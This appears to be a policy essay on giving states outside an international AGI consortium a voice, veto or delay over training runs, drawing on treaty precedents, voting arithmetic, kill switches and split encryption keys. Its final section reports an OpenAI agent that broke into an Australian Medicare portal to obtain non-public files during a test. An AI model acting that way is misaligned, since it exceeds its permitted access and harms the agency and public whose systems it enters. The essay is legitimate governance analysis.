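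The panel may also pay little attention to the dangers that matter most here. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had said that it had no working group on AGI, according to a briefing in *Artificial General Intelligence* by Glenn (2026), the head of the Millennium Project. One group did cover misalignment, meaning AI systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. But most members cared more about present harms, inequality and concentrated power, and some resisted discussing a loss of human control because they thought it hypothetical. This is Glenn's account of Bengio's views, and it predates the preliminary report. If it is accurate, an expert body that represents the world's regions will not necessarily worry more about catastrophe than the consortium's own staff.

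The Global Dialogue is a meeting at which governments, companies and others discuss AI policy. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, after the panel's co-chairs presented their findings at a United Nations briefing. Thousands of participants were welcomed at the opening session (United Nations, *Setting the Scene*). The Dialogue can compare national approaches and publish a summary, but it cannot bind anyone. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) finds the same pattern across international AI forums, where many kinds of organisation take part, states make the decisions, and the resulting commitments are not legally binding.

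The Global Dialogue on AI Governance could become more useful without gaining formal power. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) suggests that it produce a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories and thresholds for disclosure. If a consortium adopted the framework, non-member states could compare its results with a standard they had helped to write. A consortium that refused would at least have to explain why its own tests were better.

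### The Baruch Plan

The idea of a development monopoly under the UN dates from the UN's first year. In January 1946, the Assembly's first resolution created an atomic energy commission of the Security Council's members and Canada. That June the American delegate, Bernard Baruch, proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting with the supply of uranium, and would license and inspect the rest. It would also do its own research, so that its staff knew at least as much as anyone who might try to evade them. MAGIC would similarly combine a development monopoly with a ban.

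Baruch's plan gave the Authority control of dangerous work and had the Security Council punish violators. Baruch insisted that no permanent member could veto a punishment. The Assembly had no vote on what the Authority did, so even this early and ambitious plan made the project answerable to the UN mainly through the great powers.

The Soviet Union objected that the United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, while other countries would have to accept inspection and give up their own programmes. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted states to ban and destroy nuclear weapons first, and he wanted to keep the veto. Moscow also expected the United States and its friends to outvote it in any new authority, and was already working on a bomb. Historians still disagree about whether either government seriously wanted a deal.

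The commission endorsed the plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Security Council never adopted it. The Assembly approved the commission's version in November 1948 by 40 votes to 6. The vote had no practical effect because the Soviet Union still refused, and it tested its first bomb the following August. An Assembly majority could not replace the consent of a state that could build the technology by itself. Likewise, an Assembly would need the consent of the consortium, and the consortium would need the consent of any capable rival that stayed outside it.

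### Agreeing in advance to obey

Great powers once promised to follow the Assembly on a specific question. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States gave themselves a year, in their 1947 peace treaty with Italy, to decide the future of its African colonies. If they failed, they would refer the matter to the Assembly and carry out its recommendation. They failed, so the matter went to the Assembly, which rejected a first plan in May 1949. In November it recommended that Libya become independent, and Libya did so two years later.

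Members of an AI consortium could make the same promise in their founding treaty, without any change to the UN Charter, by agreeing to refer each run above the danger threshold to the Assembly and to accept its answer. The treaty would need a deadline, since the Assembly took more than a year to decide about the colonies, and a rule for what happens if the Assembly misses it.

The treaty's wording would determine who had to build a coalition. Suppose that all 193 members vote and a decision takes two-thirds, or 129 votes. If the consortium needs the Assembly's approval, 65 states can stop a training run. If a run goes ahead unless the Assembly objects, the nine founders can protect it by finding 56 friendly governments, some of which might want aid or access to AI models in return.

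The four powers accepted this arrangement when none of them could impose its preference on the other three. A consortium that already controlled the most advanced chips would have less reason to accept it. The members might agree more readily at the start, when they still needed other governments' support and had no particular training run to defend.

### Proposals to debate AGI or found an agency

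None of the main AI proposals that involve the UN goes this far. The best known is the 2025 report for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents with no authority over the Assembly. Headlines such as NDTV's *UN Sounds Alarm On AI Nearing Human-Like Intelligence 'AGI', Urges Action* made the report sound more official than it was. Glenn chaired the panel that wrote it, and Bengio and the AI researcher Stuart Russell were members.

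The panel asked the Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four measures (reproduced in *Governance of the transition to AGI*, on the blog dw2, 2025). An observatory would track progress and warn governments of dangers. A certification system would set standards for secure and trustworthy AGI. The Assembly would also consider a framework convention, a treaty that sets general aims and leaves details to later agreements, and study whether to create a UN agency.

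The convention comes closest to a consortium. It would sort AI systems by risk and set red lines that developers must not cross, and it could set up joint research facilities for the more dangerous systems. The recommendation does not specify who would approve the facilities' work. The Assembly would start the negotiations, but any control over training would depend on what governments then agreed.

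Progress has been slow. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the panel had submitted its report to the Assembly's president. A year later, Glenn's briefing still listed a request for a special session as a topic for discussion. In another presentation, *AGI Governance and the United Nations*, Glenn hoped to have the agency and national licensing systems in place within three years. The Assembly has agreed on AI in general terms, adopting one resolution proposed by the United States and another proposed by China, but neither concerned the control of AGI.

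A year before the panel's report, the Millennium Project's 2024 study of AGI governance outlined a UN agency that would certify national systems for licensing non-military AGI but build nothing itself. A consortium would apply to one of its member states for a licence, and the agency would check whether that state's procedures were sound. This might catch a careless licensing authority, but a consortium could avoid the check by classifying a training run as military.

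Founding an agency would not give the UN General Assembly lasting control over it. Mindplex's *UN General Assembly President Requested to Convene Special Session* describes a letter asking for a convention that could lead to a specialised agency. Existing specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization, have their own treaties, budgets and governing bodies. The Assembly can make recommendations to them but cannot direct their daily work. Non-member states that wanted influence over training would need the agency's own rules to provide it.

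*Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) describes a Global AGI Agency that would have much more direct control. In this scenario, the world has built a single AGI, and the agency is its main controller. Bullock would design the AGI as an "open agency", an organised system of separate parts that people can supervise, because he considers this safer and more transparent than a single unified agent. The Future of Life Institute's *A Global AGI Agency* (2024) describes a partnership between leading companies and a coalition of the United States, the European Union and China. The UN and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, would jointly house it.

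Bullock includes mechanisms for democratic accountability and access, but the coalition and the companies would lead, and his outline gives the General Assembly no vote on training. He lists representation, fairness and the limits of democratic accountability among ten challenges for the plan. The Global Governance Institute, which published the study, presents it as an idealised scenario.

MAGIC has no role for the Assembly, although *Taking control* claims that the consortium would give the world democratic oversight of dangerous AI.

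### An assembly built into the project

The most detailed proposal of this kind would create a new assembly instead of using the UN's. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes a treaty organisation under UN auspices that would ban unauthorised AGI development and coordinate an international research programme. Its General Assembly, which would include member states, companies and civil society groups, would set strategy, approve budgets, ratify major policies and elect people to the other governing bodies.

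States with advanced AI would receive 100 base votes each, states in a middle tier 50, and the rest 25. Companies and civil society groups would share 200 votes. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of all weighted votes, and procedural ones a simple majority. No member or coalition could exercise more than 40 per cent of the voting power. Christoph does not say how many states would be in each tier, so the table assumes that every UN member joins, with 5 states in the top tier and 40 in the middle.

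| Group | Base votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 states with 100 votes each | 500 | 7.8% |
| 40 states with 50 votes each | 2,000 | 31.3% |
| 148 states with 25 votes each | 3,700 | 57.8% |
| Companies and civil society | 200 | 3.1% |
| **Total** | **6,400** | **100%** |

The lowest tier has a majority of the base votes. If its 148 states acted as a coalition, the cap would cut them to 40 per cent, or 2,560 votes. They could still block a critical decision, which needs 4,267 votes, because everyone else together has only 2,700. Even 86 of them could block it by withholding their 2,150 votes, which is slightly more than a third of the total and well below the cap.

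The cap therefore limits the poorer states' power to pass decisions but not their power to block them. If "coalition" means any group that votes the same way, no critical decision could pass, because the required two-thirds majority would itself be a coalition that exceeds the cap. Christoph presumably means formal alliances, in which case 148 states could avoid the cap by forming two of them.

These figures leave out the extra votes that top-tier states would receive for their technological contributions and middle-tier states for their populations. Christoph gives no formula for either. If only the five leading states received extra votes, slightly more than 490 each would let them block critical decisions together. If the top two tiers received 4,700 extra votes in all, the lowest tier would fall to exactly a third of the total and, ignoring the cap, could no longer block decisions alone.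 Whoever wrote the formula could therefore decide in advance whether the poorest states could block critical decisions on their own.

Even with a secure block, these states could not directly stop a training run. A Scientific Advisory Board would approve research proposals, and an Ethics and Equity Commission would review them before development began. An Executive Council could order a dangerous system to shut down. According to the Future of Life Institute, which funded the proposal, major AI powers would have guaranteed seats on that council. The assembly would influence these bodies mainly by choosing their other members and approving the annual budget. Refusing the budget could halt research, but the same fund would pay for safety work and for tracking others' computing power, so a refusal might increase the danger.

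A tribunal offers a faster route. Disputes involving an immediate safety risk would get a hearing within 48 hours, so a small member state might challenge a run almost as soon as it learned of it. But only the Executive Council could impose temporary measures while the case continued, and the states running the project would have seats on the council.

Christoph could give the assembly more control by classing very large training runs as critical decisions. The threshold would have to be far higher than the 1,000 petaflop-days (about 10^23 operations) he sets for reporting and monitoring, because an assembly that voted on every run above that level would have little time to examine any of them. Forethought's limit on training elsewhere is nearly 12,000 times Christoph's threshold. The rule should also require approval to start or continue a run. If halting a run took a two-thirds vote instead,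 the power to block would pass from the smaller states to the leading states, which could use it against them.

Enforcement might also fail because of Security Council vetoes. Christoph criticises these vetoes and excludes them from his own organisation, but he relies on the Council to support action against states that break the rules. A permanent member could block action against itself or an ally, so the stalemate he tries to avoid would return in the hardest cases.

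States outside the organisation would have no votes, even though companies could have some. Every country could join, and poor countries could probably afford membership because contributions to the core budget would depend partly on national income. If all the other states and groups in the example joined, only 55 of the 148 poorest states would need to join for that tier to keep its blocking power, counting base votes alone. If no more than 55 did, the other 93 would depend on them to refuse a risk on their behalf.

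## A right to block or delay

If a charter gave non-member states a right to block scaling decisions, they could refuse a risk themselves instead of relying on friendly members to refuse it for them.

### The argument from consent

Most people accept that it is wrong to expose others to a grave and avoidable danger without their consent. A surgeon needs the patient's consent even for an operation that would probably help. By the same reasoning, a consortium planning a training run with a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe should get the consent of the people it would endanger, and in practice only their governments can give it on their behalf.

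The usual alternative to consent is compensation. For example, a factory may be allowed to pollute a river if it pays the fishermen downstream. But a catastrophe caused by advanced AI might leave nobody able to pay, or nobody to receive the money, so non-member states can't rely on claiming damages later.

When all the members want to continue, outsiders can change the decision only if they have a separate right to block. Without that right, the members can outvote or ignore them, as the nine founders could in Forethought's draft, so votes inside the project may not be enough.

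The main difficulty with this argument is that people constantly impose small risks on each other. Drivers endanger pedestrians without asking them, and if everyone exposed to any risk had a veto, almost all activity would stop. The argument therefore has to be limited to grave risks. It is more convincing for a frontier training run than for driving, because a few people would be making one decision that could harm everybody at once. But a government might not represent its people, and blocking a run would also harm people if the run would have led to cures for diseases. The argument justifies giving outsiders' objections great weight, but I doubt it justifies letting one government stop all the others.

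### What more consent costs

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), in the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*. They consider a group in which some number of members must agree before the group acts. Each member expects some harm from decisions that others take against his or her interests. This external cost falls as the required number rises, and reaches zero when everyone must agree. The cost of reaching decisions rises with the required number, steeply so near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two costs.

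For a scaling decision, the external cost is the harm to outsiders who did not want the run. In the earlier example, outsiders stood to gain 2 but had an expected loss of 15, for a net loss of 13. The table, again using illustrative numbers, shows how the costs might change as more outsiders have to consent, for that run and for one with ten times as much at stake.

| Outsiders who must consent | Harm to the unwilling | Cost of deciding | Total | Harm from the graver run | Total for the graver run |
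|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 0 | 13 | 130 | 130 |
| 40% | 7 | 1 | 8 | 120 | 121 |
| 60% | 4 | 2 | 6 | 110 | 112 |
| 80% | 2 | 5 | 7 | 80 | 85 |
| All | 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The best voting rule is 60 per cent for the ordinary training run and unanimity for the more dangerous one. The unanimity result fits Buchanan and Tullock's view that people facing severe damage will reject any rule that falls far short of unanimity. Their example is a town that needs nearly all the neighbours to agree before it lets an owner change the permitted use of a piece of land.

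But a cost of 20 for unanimity is probably far too low for 184 governments. Buchanan and Tullock count the value of agreements that people never reach as part of this cost, and think it might approach infinity in a large group. If the cost were 200, requiring 80 per cent would be best even for the graver run.

In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock consider groups whose members differ sharply. Such groups find it especially hard to agree, but their members also have the most to fear from each other and so insist on near-unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that these groups should decide fewer things collectively. The world's governments are such a group, which is a reason to give non-member states a strong power to block a few very dangerous training runs and no power to block the rest.

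The theory fits a consortium imperfectly. Buchanan and Tullock imagine people choosing a rule without knowing which later decisions will hurt them, and they note that someone who expects to be dictator expects no external costs. A consortium's founders are close to that position because they already know they will do the scaling. Unanimity is also not the perfect protection the theory assumes, since a block could harm outsiders if a less careful developer trained the system instead.

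### The holdout problem

When a decision requires nearly everyone's agreement, each party has a monopoly on its own consent, which the others need. It can refuse in order to extract payment, even if it would be happy with the decision. Buchanan and Tullock expect the most stubborn and apparently unreasonable negotiators to gain the most.

Giving each outsider a veto can stop a run that could benefit everyone. At a 1 per cent probability of catastrophe, the members in the earlier example have a net gain of 9, and outsiders together have a net loss of 1. The members could pay the outsiders 1 to cover their loss and still keep 8. But if each of 184 outsiders had a veto and demanded just 0.1, the total would be 18.4, which is more than the members' gain, so they would abandon the run.

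Governments do use vetoes to bargain for other things. Sweden needed every member's approval to join NATO, and Turkey delayed its approval for about twenty months. Turkey complained that Sweden sheltered Kurdish militants, but its president also linked the approval to a purchase of American fighter jets. The United States approved the sale within days of Turkey's ratification in January 2024. A charter could not simply forbid such holdouts, because a government that wants money can raise the same objections as one that is genuinely afraid.

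A better remedy is to ensure that no single state's consent is necessary. Buchanan and Tullock describe a rule in some towns under which 20 per cent of nearby property owners can block a change in land use. An owner offered compensation will hesitate to refuse it, because too few neighbours might join the protest to block the change. With 184 non-members, a 20 per cent threshold would require 37 governments to block a decision.

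The share of governments needed to block a run determines who can exploit whom. If 37 governments can block it, the members must keep 148 from objecting, and a determined group can demand a lot in return for its consent. If a block takes 60 per cent, or 111 governments, the members need only 74 not to object. They could pay the 74 that demand the least and leave the others with the risk.

A double majority requires separate majorities of members and non-members, so the members can't outvote the non-members by increasing their own numbers or investment. However, the members would need to persuade only a bare majority of the non-members.

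A suspensive veto, which can delay a decision but not block it, limits how much a non-member can demand for its consent. Members will not pay more to avoid a six-month delay than the delay would cost them, however much the training run is worth to them. Britain's House of Lords has this kind of veto and can delay most bills for about a year.

If non-member states can block only runs past a danger threshold, there are fewer occasions for bargaining. But members then have a reason to raise the threshold or plan runs that stay just below it. Non-member states would therefore also need the right to block changes to the threshold.

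### Three rules in force

Existing treaties contain several of these devices, but the states that can use them are parties to the treaty.

| Treaty or body | Who can object | Effect of an objection | States outside the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Half of the developing countries voting, or half of the other parties voting | Blocks a change in the controls | No vote |
| Seabed Authority's Council | A majority of any one chamber | Blocks most substantive decisions, but not a mining plan that its experts support | May observe |
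| Espoo Convention | A party that a neighbour's project may affect | The neighbour must consult but may go ahead | No right to notice under the treaty |

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Its parties can tighten the limits on chemicals already listed without ratifying a new treaty. The original text, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), required support from two-thirds of the parties voting, which together had to account for at least half of total consumption. A few heavy consumers could therefore block a change. UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)* replaced the consumption test with a double majority. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. Originally, a developing country counted toward the first majority only if it used less than 0.3 kilograms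 of the main chemicals per person a year.

Under the current rule, in UNEP's *Article 2*, the parties must receive any proposal at least six months before the meeting and must try to reach consensus before they vote. The decision binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. So far, the parties have made these adjustments by consensus, so the double majority has mattered only as a threat, if at all.

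Outsiders to an AI consortium would want a similar change, from votes that reflect economic weight to a separate count of the weaker states. But the developing countries that gained this power were members, and the treaty punished states that stayed out. Under the amendment, members had to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993, unless a meeting of the members found that the non-member was complying anyway. Blocking a vote would also have a different effect in a consortium. A failed vote on a stricter chemical limit leaves the existing limit in place and so allows more production, whereas a failed vote to authorise a training run would stop the run.

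The International Seabed Authority regulates mining of the ocean floor beyond national waters. It is somewhat like a consortium because, under its *Consolidation of Part XI* (2025), it controls mining on behalf of humanity and could also mine through a body of its own. Every party to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea is automatically a member.

The Authority's Council has 36 members, and a 1994 agreement, reproduced in ChanRobles Virtual Law Library's *Section 3. Decision-Making*, divides most of them into chambers. One chamber has four members representing large consumers or importers of the minerals, a second has four representing the largest investors in seabed mining, and a third has four representing major exporters. The developing countries elected for special interests or for geographical balance form the fourth. If the Council can't reach consensus, most substantive decisions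 need two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block them. Three of the four investors can therefore block a proposal that the other 33 members support.

Mining plans are instead approved by default. Once the Authority's legal and technical commission recommends a plan, the Council must approve it unless two-thirds vote against it, including a majority in every chamber. If the Council does not decide within a set period, normally 60 days, the plan counts as approved. If everyone votes, two of the four investors can save a plan that the other 34 members oppose. If a consortium copied these chambers but made approval of a training run the default, it could still leave outsiders almost powerless.

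A minority of members can also delay votes in the Authority's Assembly, where every member has a seat. Under the United Nations' *Section 4. The Authority*, one-fifth of the members can postpone the first vote on a substantive question by up to five days, but only once. One-quarter can require a legal opinion on a proposal from a special chamber of the law-of-the-sea tribunal, and the Assembly must defer its vote until it receives the opinion.

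None of these rules stops a capable state that never joined. The United States attends the Authority's meetings as an observer but does not take part in decisions. *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, by Alberts and Alegría, found that at least seven companies had filed about a dozen applications with the US government since April 2025 to explore or mine the international seabed. The government handles them under a 1980 US law and regards seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas. The Authority disputes this, and 46 countries have called for a slowdown in the industry. One applicant expected in November 2026 that the US would decide by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

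The Espoo Convention of 1991, which mostly covers Europe, deals with projects that could harm the environment across a border, such as nuclear power stations and large dams. A government planning one must notify any affected party no later than it informs its own public. It must also provide an environmental assessment, let people in the affected area comment, and consult the other government about alternatives, including not building at all. It then makes the decision itself, but it must take due account of the comments and consultations and send the other government its reasons.

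Of the three examples, an affected government under Espoo is the closest to an outsider, because it has joined the treaty but not the project. It is also the only one that cannot block. In 2019 the treaty's parties found that Belarus had broken its rules when choosing a site for a nuclear power station about 50 kilometres from Lithuania's capital, Vilnius. The first reactor began supplying electricity the following year, despite Lithuania's objections.

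### A six-month delay in practice

Suppose that the nine founders in Forethought's draft are the only members of a consortium. The other 184 UN members can delay any run above the danger threshold by six months if 60 per cent of them, or 111 governments, object. The procedure might look like this:

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The project gives an independent registrar the run's planned size and start date, test results from its latest model, and the conditions under which it would stop |
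| 10 | The registrar confirms that the notice is complete and sends it to all 184 governments, which starts the clock |
| 70 | The objection period ends, and the run may begin if fewer than 111 governments have objected |
| 253 | If at least 111 have objected, the six-month delay ends and the run may begin |

The registrar decides when the clock starts because, if either side controlled the start, the project might send a nearly empty file and wait, or the outsiders might keep asking for more information. The charter must also specify whether the objection period counts towards the six months. If it did, the run could begin on day 193.

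All 184 governments need enough information to judge the risk, but sending them every test result would be close to publishing the results. The project could send each government a summary and show the sensitive results to a small panel of experts chosen by the non-members. None of this would help if the project hid the run or disclosed it late.

If delaying a run required 111 objections, governments that did not reply could decide the result. With only 120 replies, 92.5 per cent of those replying would have to object. The charter could instead require objections from 60 per cent of those replying, with a minimum of 80 replies. As few as 48 governments could then delay a run.

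The members could keep the delay from slowing them down by giving notice long before their computers were ready. Requiring the notice to include test results from the latest model would make this harder, because those results would not exist until late in the planning. The members could also split a large training run into several smaller ones to stay under the threshold, so the threshold should cover all the computation that goes into a system, including any added later.

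The six months would be useful only if people worked on the problem. Outside experts could test the latest model, and the project could improve its safeguards. Outsiders could not object a second time unless the project then changed the run substantially, in which case it would have to give notice again.

A rival developer outside the consortium could keep training during the six-month delay. A consortium with a nine-month lead would then have three months left, while one with a four-month lead might end up two months behind. The rival might also learn the size and timing of the consortium's next run from the notice.

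Whether the delay reduces the danger depends on how likely the rival is to overtake. Suppose that a catastrophe would cost the world 400 and that the consortium's run has a 5 per cent chance of causing one, for an expected loss of 20. Six months of safety work would reduce the chance to 3 per cent and the expected loss to 12. A less careful rival would run a 10 per cent risk, for an expected loss of 40. If q is the probability that the rival overtakes and its run replaces the consortium's, the expected loss with a delay is

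(1 − q) × 12 + q × 40 = 12 + 28q.

This is less than 20 if q is below about 29 per cent, ignoring the harm from receiving the benefits later. If the delay does not improve safety, any chance of the rival overtaking makes the delay harmful. An effective ban on training elsewhere would therefore make it much safer to grant a right to block.

The rival might also be one of the 184 states and object in order to catch up. The charter could deny a vote to any state that trained above the permitted limit. Forethought's test of good standing would do this, but the founders would decide who passed it.

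### Kill switches and divided weights

A consortium could ignore a legal right to block and start the run anyway. The kill switches and divided weights in Forethought's proposal, meant to prevent an American takeover, would make a block physically enforceable. The leaders of every founding member would have access to the switches, and half the computing power would be in founding countries other than the United States. Nobody could read the encrypted weights unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. Neither safeguard appears in Forethought's draft treaty text.

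The kill switches could be far more powerful than the founders' votes. If a founder can use them alone, any of the nine can stop the whole project, which none of the smaller founders could do by voting. If several must act together, each gains much less power. Forethought does not say which it intends. MacAskill suspects that the United States would refuse the switches and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those.

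Dividing access to the weights is easier than it sounds. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key, which is itself just a large number. In a method called Shamir's secret sharing, a simple version for three people starts with a straight line that crosses the vertical axis of a graph at the secret number. Each person receives one point on the line. Any two people can redraw the line and read off the number, but one point alone reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. For nine founders, of whom six must agree, the project would use a curve that takes six points to determine:

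f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Here s is the key, and the other coefficients are random. The calculation uses a finite set of numbers, so that five points reveal nothing about s. Any four founders could therefore keep the weights locked by refusing to contribute their points.

The lock works only on stored weights, because a system's weights have to be readable while it is training or running. During that time, whoever controls the data centre might copy them. The lock also can't stop a training run that starts from scratch, since that run doesn't need stored weights. The divided key would be most useful when the project wanted to resume training after a pause, because it would have to unlock the stored model first.

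Non-members could hold parts of a key too. The project could encrypt the weights a second time and divide the second key among five non-members chosen by the other non-members. Any three of the five could release it. Unlocking the model would then take six founders and three non-members, a double majority enforced by the encryption. A thief who stole the non-members' key could not use it without the founders' key.

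The larger risk is that the non-members' key would be unavailable when the project needed it. Governments can lose their parts or let hackers steal them, and a rival could bribe or threaten three of the five to keep the model locked. Three governments could also refuse to unlock it until they were paid. This might matter in an emergency, such as when the project needed the model to repair a dangerous flaw in a system already in use.

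Giving non-members a kill switch would be more dangerous. It would require a channel for shutting down a data centre remotely, and an attacker who found that channel could use it too. A false signal could interrupt safety tests or services that hospitals relied on. Non-members would also need on-site inspectors to be sure that the switch still worked.

Even a project with fewer participants has raised doubts about security. A reader of Forethought's study of Intelsat objected online that a multilateral project could hardly stop the technology from spreading, and that this alone might make it undesirable. Forethought replied by pointing to limited membership, strict security rules and the division of encrypted weights among the founders. It also argued that participating countries would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves. The same might be true of non-members that hold a key,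 but each additional keyholder would need protection against theft and coercion.

A divided key also works poorly for a temporary delay. The charter might oblige non-members to release their key after six months, but they could refuse, and the delay would become a veto. The project could leave a spare key with a custodian who would release it on the due date. If the members controlled the custodian, however, they could get the key and resume training early.

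## Observers, consultation and early warning

Members would find it much easier to let outsiders watch a scaling decision than to let them block it. Observers can see how members prepare the decision, and consultation lets them comment on it. Because neither gives them a vote, they cannot demand payment for their consent, and members keep all their votes.

### The case for a voice without a vote

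The members could benefit too, because they may be wrong about the danger. People who have spent years building a system want it to work, and outsiders may notice problems they miss. In October 2026, two outside researchers finished a three-week stress test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR, the nonprofit evaluator that employs one of the researchers.

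The earlier example shows how valuable such a discovery could be. Suppose the members' 5 per cent estimate of the chance of catastrophe is an average of two possibilities: an 80 per cent chance that the system is fairly safe, with a 1 per cent risk, and a 20 per cent chance that it is dangerous, with a 21 per cent risk. The members cannot tell which is true, so they go ahead. Observers who could tell would give them a selfish reason to stop in the dangerous case, because their expected loss of 21 would exceed their gain of 10.

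| Expected net gain | No observers | Observers spot half of the dangerous systems | Observers spot all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 5 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Outsiders | −13 | −6.9 | −0.8 |
| World | −8 | −0.8 | 6.4 |

Members gain from listening to observers' warnings even if they give no weight to outsiders' losses, and outsiders gain far more. False alarms would reduce the benefit, but observers who spot every dangerous system would have to wrongly flag about 30 per cent of the safe ones before listening to them left members worse off.

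If observers confirmed that the risk was 5 per cent, though, the members would still go ahead. The observers could then only raise an alarm while the decision was still open, hoping to sway other governments or voters in member states. This is much weaker protection than a vote, but outsiders could probably get it sooner.

### Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein

Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein belong to the European Economic Area (EEA), which gives them access to the European Union's single market. In return they adopt most of the market's rules, although they have no vote in the EU bodies that make them. The EEA Agreement, in force since 1994, gives them a part in preparing the rules instead:

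1. While it drafts a law, the European Commission must informally seek advice from the three states' experts in the same way as from the EU members' experts.
2. When the Commission sends its proposal to the Council, where EU governments vote, it also sends copies to the three states. Either side can ask for an exchange of views in a joint committee.
3. Before the Council decides, either side can ask for further consultation at significant moments.
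4. Once the EU has adopted the law, the joint committee decides whether to add it to the EEA Agreement. The three states must speak with one voice there, so any of them can hold up the law for all three. If the deadlock lasts, the EU can normally treat the related part of the agreement as suspended.

Experts from the three states tend to have the most influence at the start, when the Commission needs technical advice and has not committed itself to a text, and much less once EU governments and the European Parliament begin to bargain. A Norwegian government commission concluded in its 2012 review of the arrangement, *Outside and Inside*, that Norway had no significant influence on decisions with direct consequences for it. Observers at a consortium would likewise need to be involved while the project was still designing a training run, because the members would have bought the chips and settled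 their differences by the time they voted.

The three states can also refuse an EU law and keep it out of their own territory, as Norway threatened to do with a postal directive in 2011 before a later government gave way. Non-member states would have no equivalent power over a training run, because its effects could reach them whether or not they accepted it. However, the EU consults the three states partly because it wants them to apply its rules, and a consortium that needed outsiders to enforce its ban on training would have a similar reason to consult them.

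### The Financial Stability Board's regional groups

Like an AI accident, a bank failure can damage the economies of countries that had no part in supervising the bank. After the 2008 crisis, the G20 governments created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to coordinate financial regulation. Its members come from 24 countries and the EU. In 2011 it set up six regional groups, where members meet officials from about 70 other countries and territories.

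A member and a non-member jointly chair each group. The groups discuss weaknesses in the financial system and the FSB's plans for new standards. The non-member chairs can attend the FSB's plenary, its decision-making body, as observers. The plenary decides by consensus among the members.

The groups' achievements are difficult to measure because a consensus leaves no record of who persuaded whom. Emily Jones and Peter Knaack argue in *Global Financial Regulation* (2019) that international standards still serve poorer countries outside the main financial centres badly, even though many of those countries adopt them. The FSB's standards are not legally binding, so a non-member can adapt or ignore a bad one, though this does some harm to its reputation with investors. A state outside an AI consortium could not adapt the consortium's training runs in the same way.

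Non-members could choose a small panel of experts to see sensitive results, with each of six regional groups choosing one expert. Periodic meetings of these groups would not be enough, because a three-month training run could begin and end between two of them.

### The boards in "Building CERN for AI"

Experts could also watch a consortium from inside. *Building CERN for AI* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, proposes a European institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI, costing €30–35 billion over three years. Its first members would be EU and EEA states and partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada. CFG wants it to eventually be capable of building the world's most advanced systems.

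A board of member governments would control the consortium. Voting power would depend partly on investment, and major decisions, including significant scaling decisions, would need a weighted supermajority. Two independent boards would advise the governing board.

| | Mission Alignment Board | Scaling and Deployment Board |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Whether the institution keeps to its purpose | Whether to scale up programmes and release models |
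| Audits | Strategic matters, with parts of the results made public | Compliance with the safety and security framework |
| Writes | A plan for adding checks as AI advances | The safety framework, together with management |
| Members chosen by | The existing members, if the governments approve | The governments, in staggered terms |

The boards could expose a broken promise. Management could not edit the published parts of the Mission Alignment Board's audits, and a run that violated the safety framework should appear in the other board's audit. Staggered terms would also slow any attempt by governments to replace a whole board of critics.

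Neither board could stop a run that the governments wanted. CFG describes the scaling board's recommendations as advisory and leaves ultimate control with the member countries. However, the plan has the governments approve scaling decisions "proposed by" the scaling board. If nobody else could propose a run, the board could prevent one by not proposing it. CFG does not say whether it intends this, and the rest of the plan suggests it does not.

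Under CFG's plan, states outside the institution would gain little directly. The governments' board must serve the citizens of participating nations and has no formal external oversight. Partial members would pay to join less sensitive research but would have no vote. The expert boards have no seats for other states and no obligation to consider harm there.

The plan for adding checks could fix part of this without a new treaty. It would specify in advance which capability levels automatically trigger new oversight. For example, the scaling board could open to experts chosen by non-members once a system reached the danger threshold. The governments would have to approve this trigger, but they might agree more readily while the threshold was still far away.

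### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how slowly a warning can arrive when nobody is required to send it. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents released to the Australian parliament to reconstruct what happened next.

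| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
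| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |

Because the harm was small, the case is better evidence about warnings than about catastrophes. The agent saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

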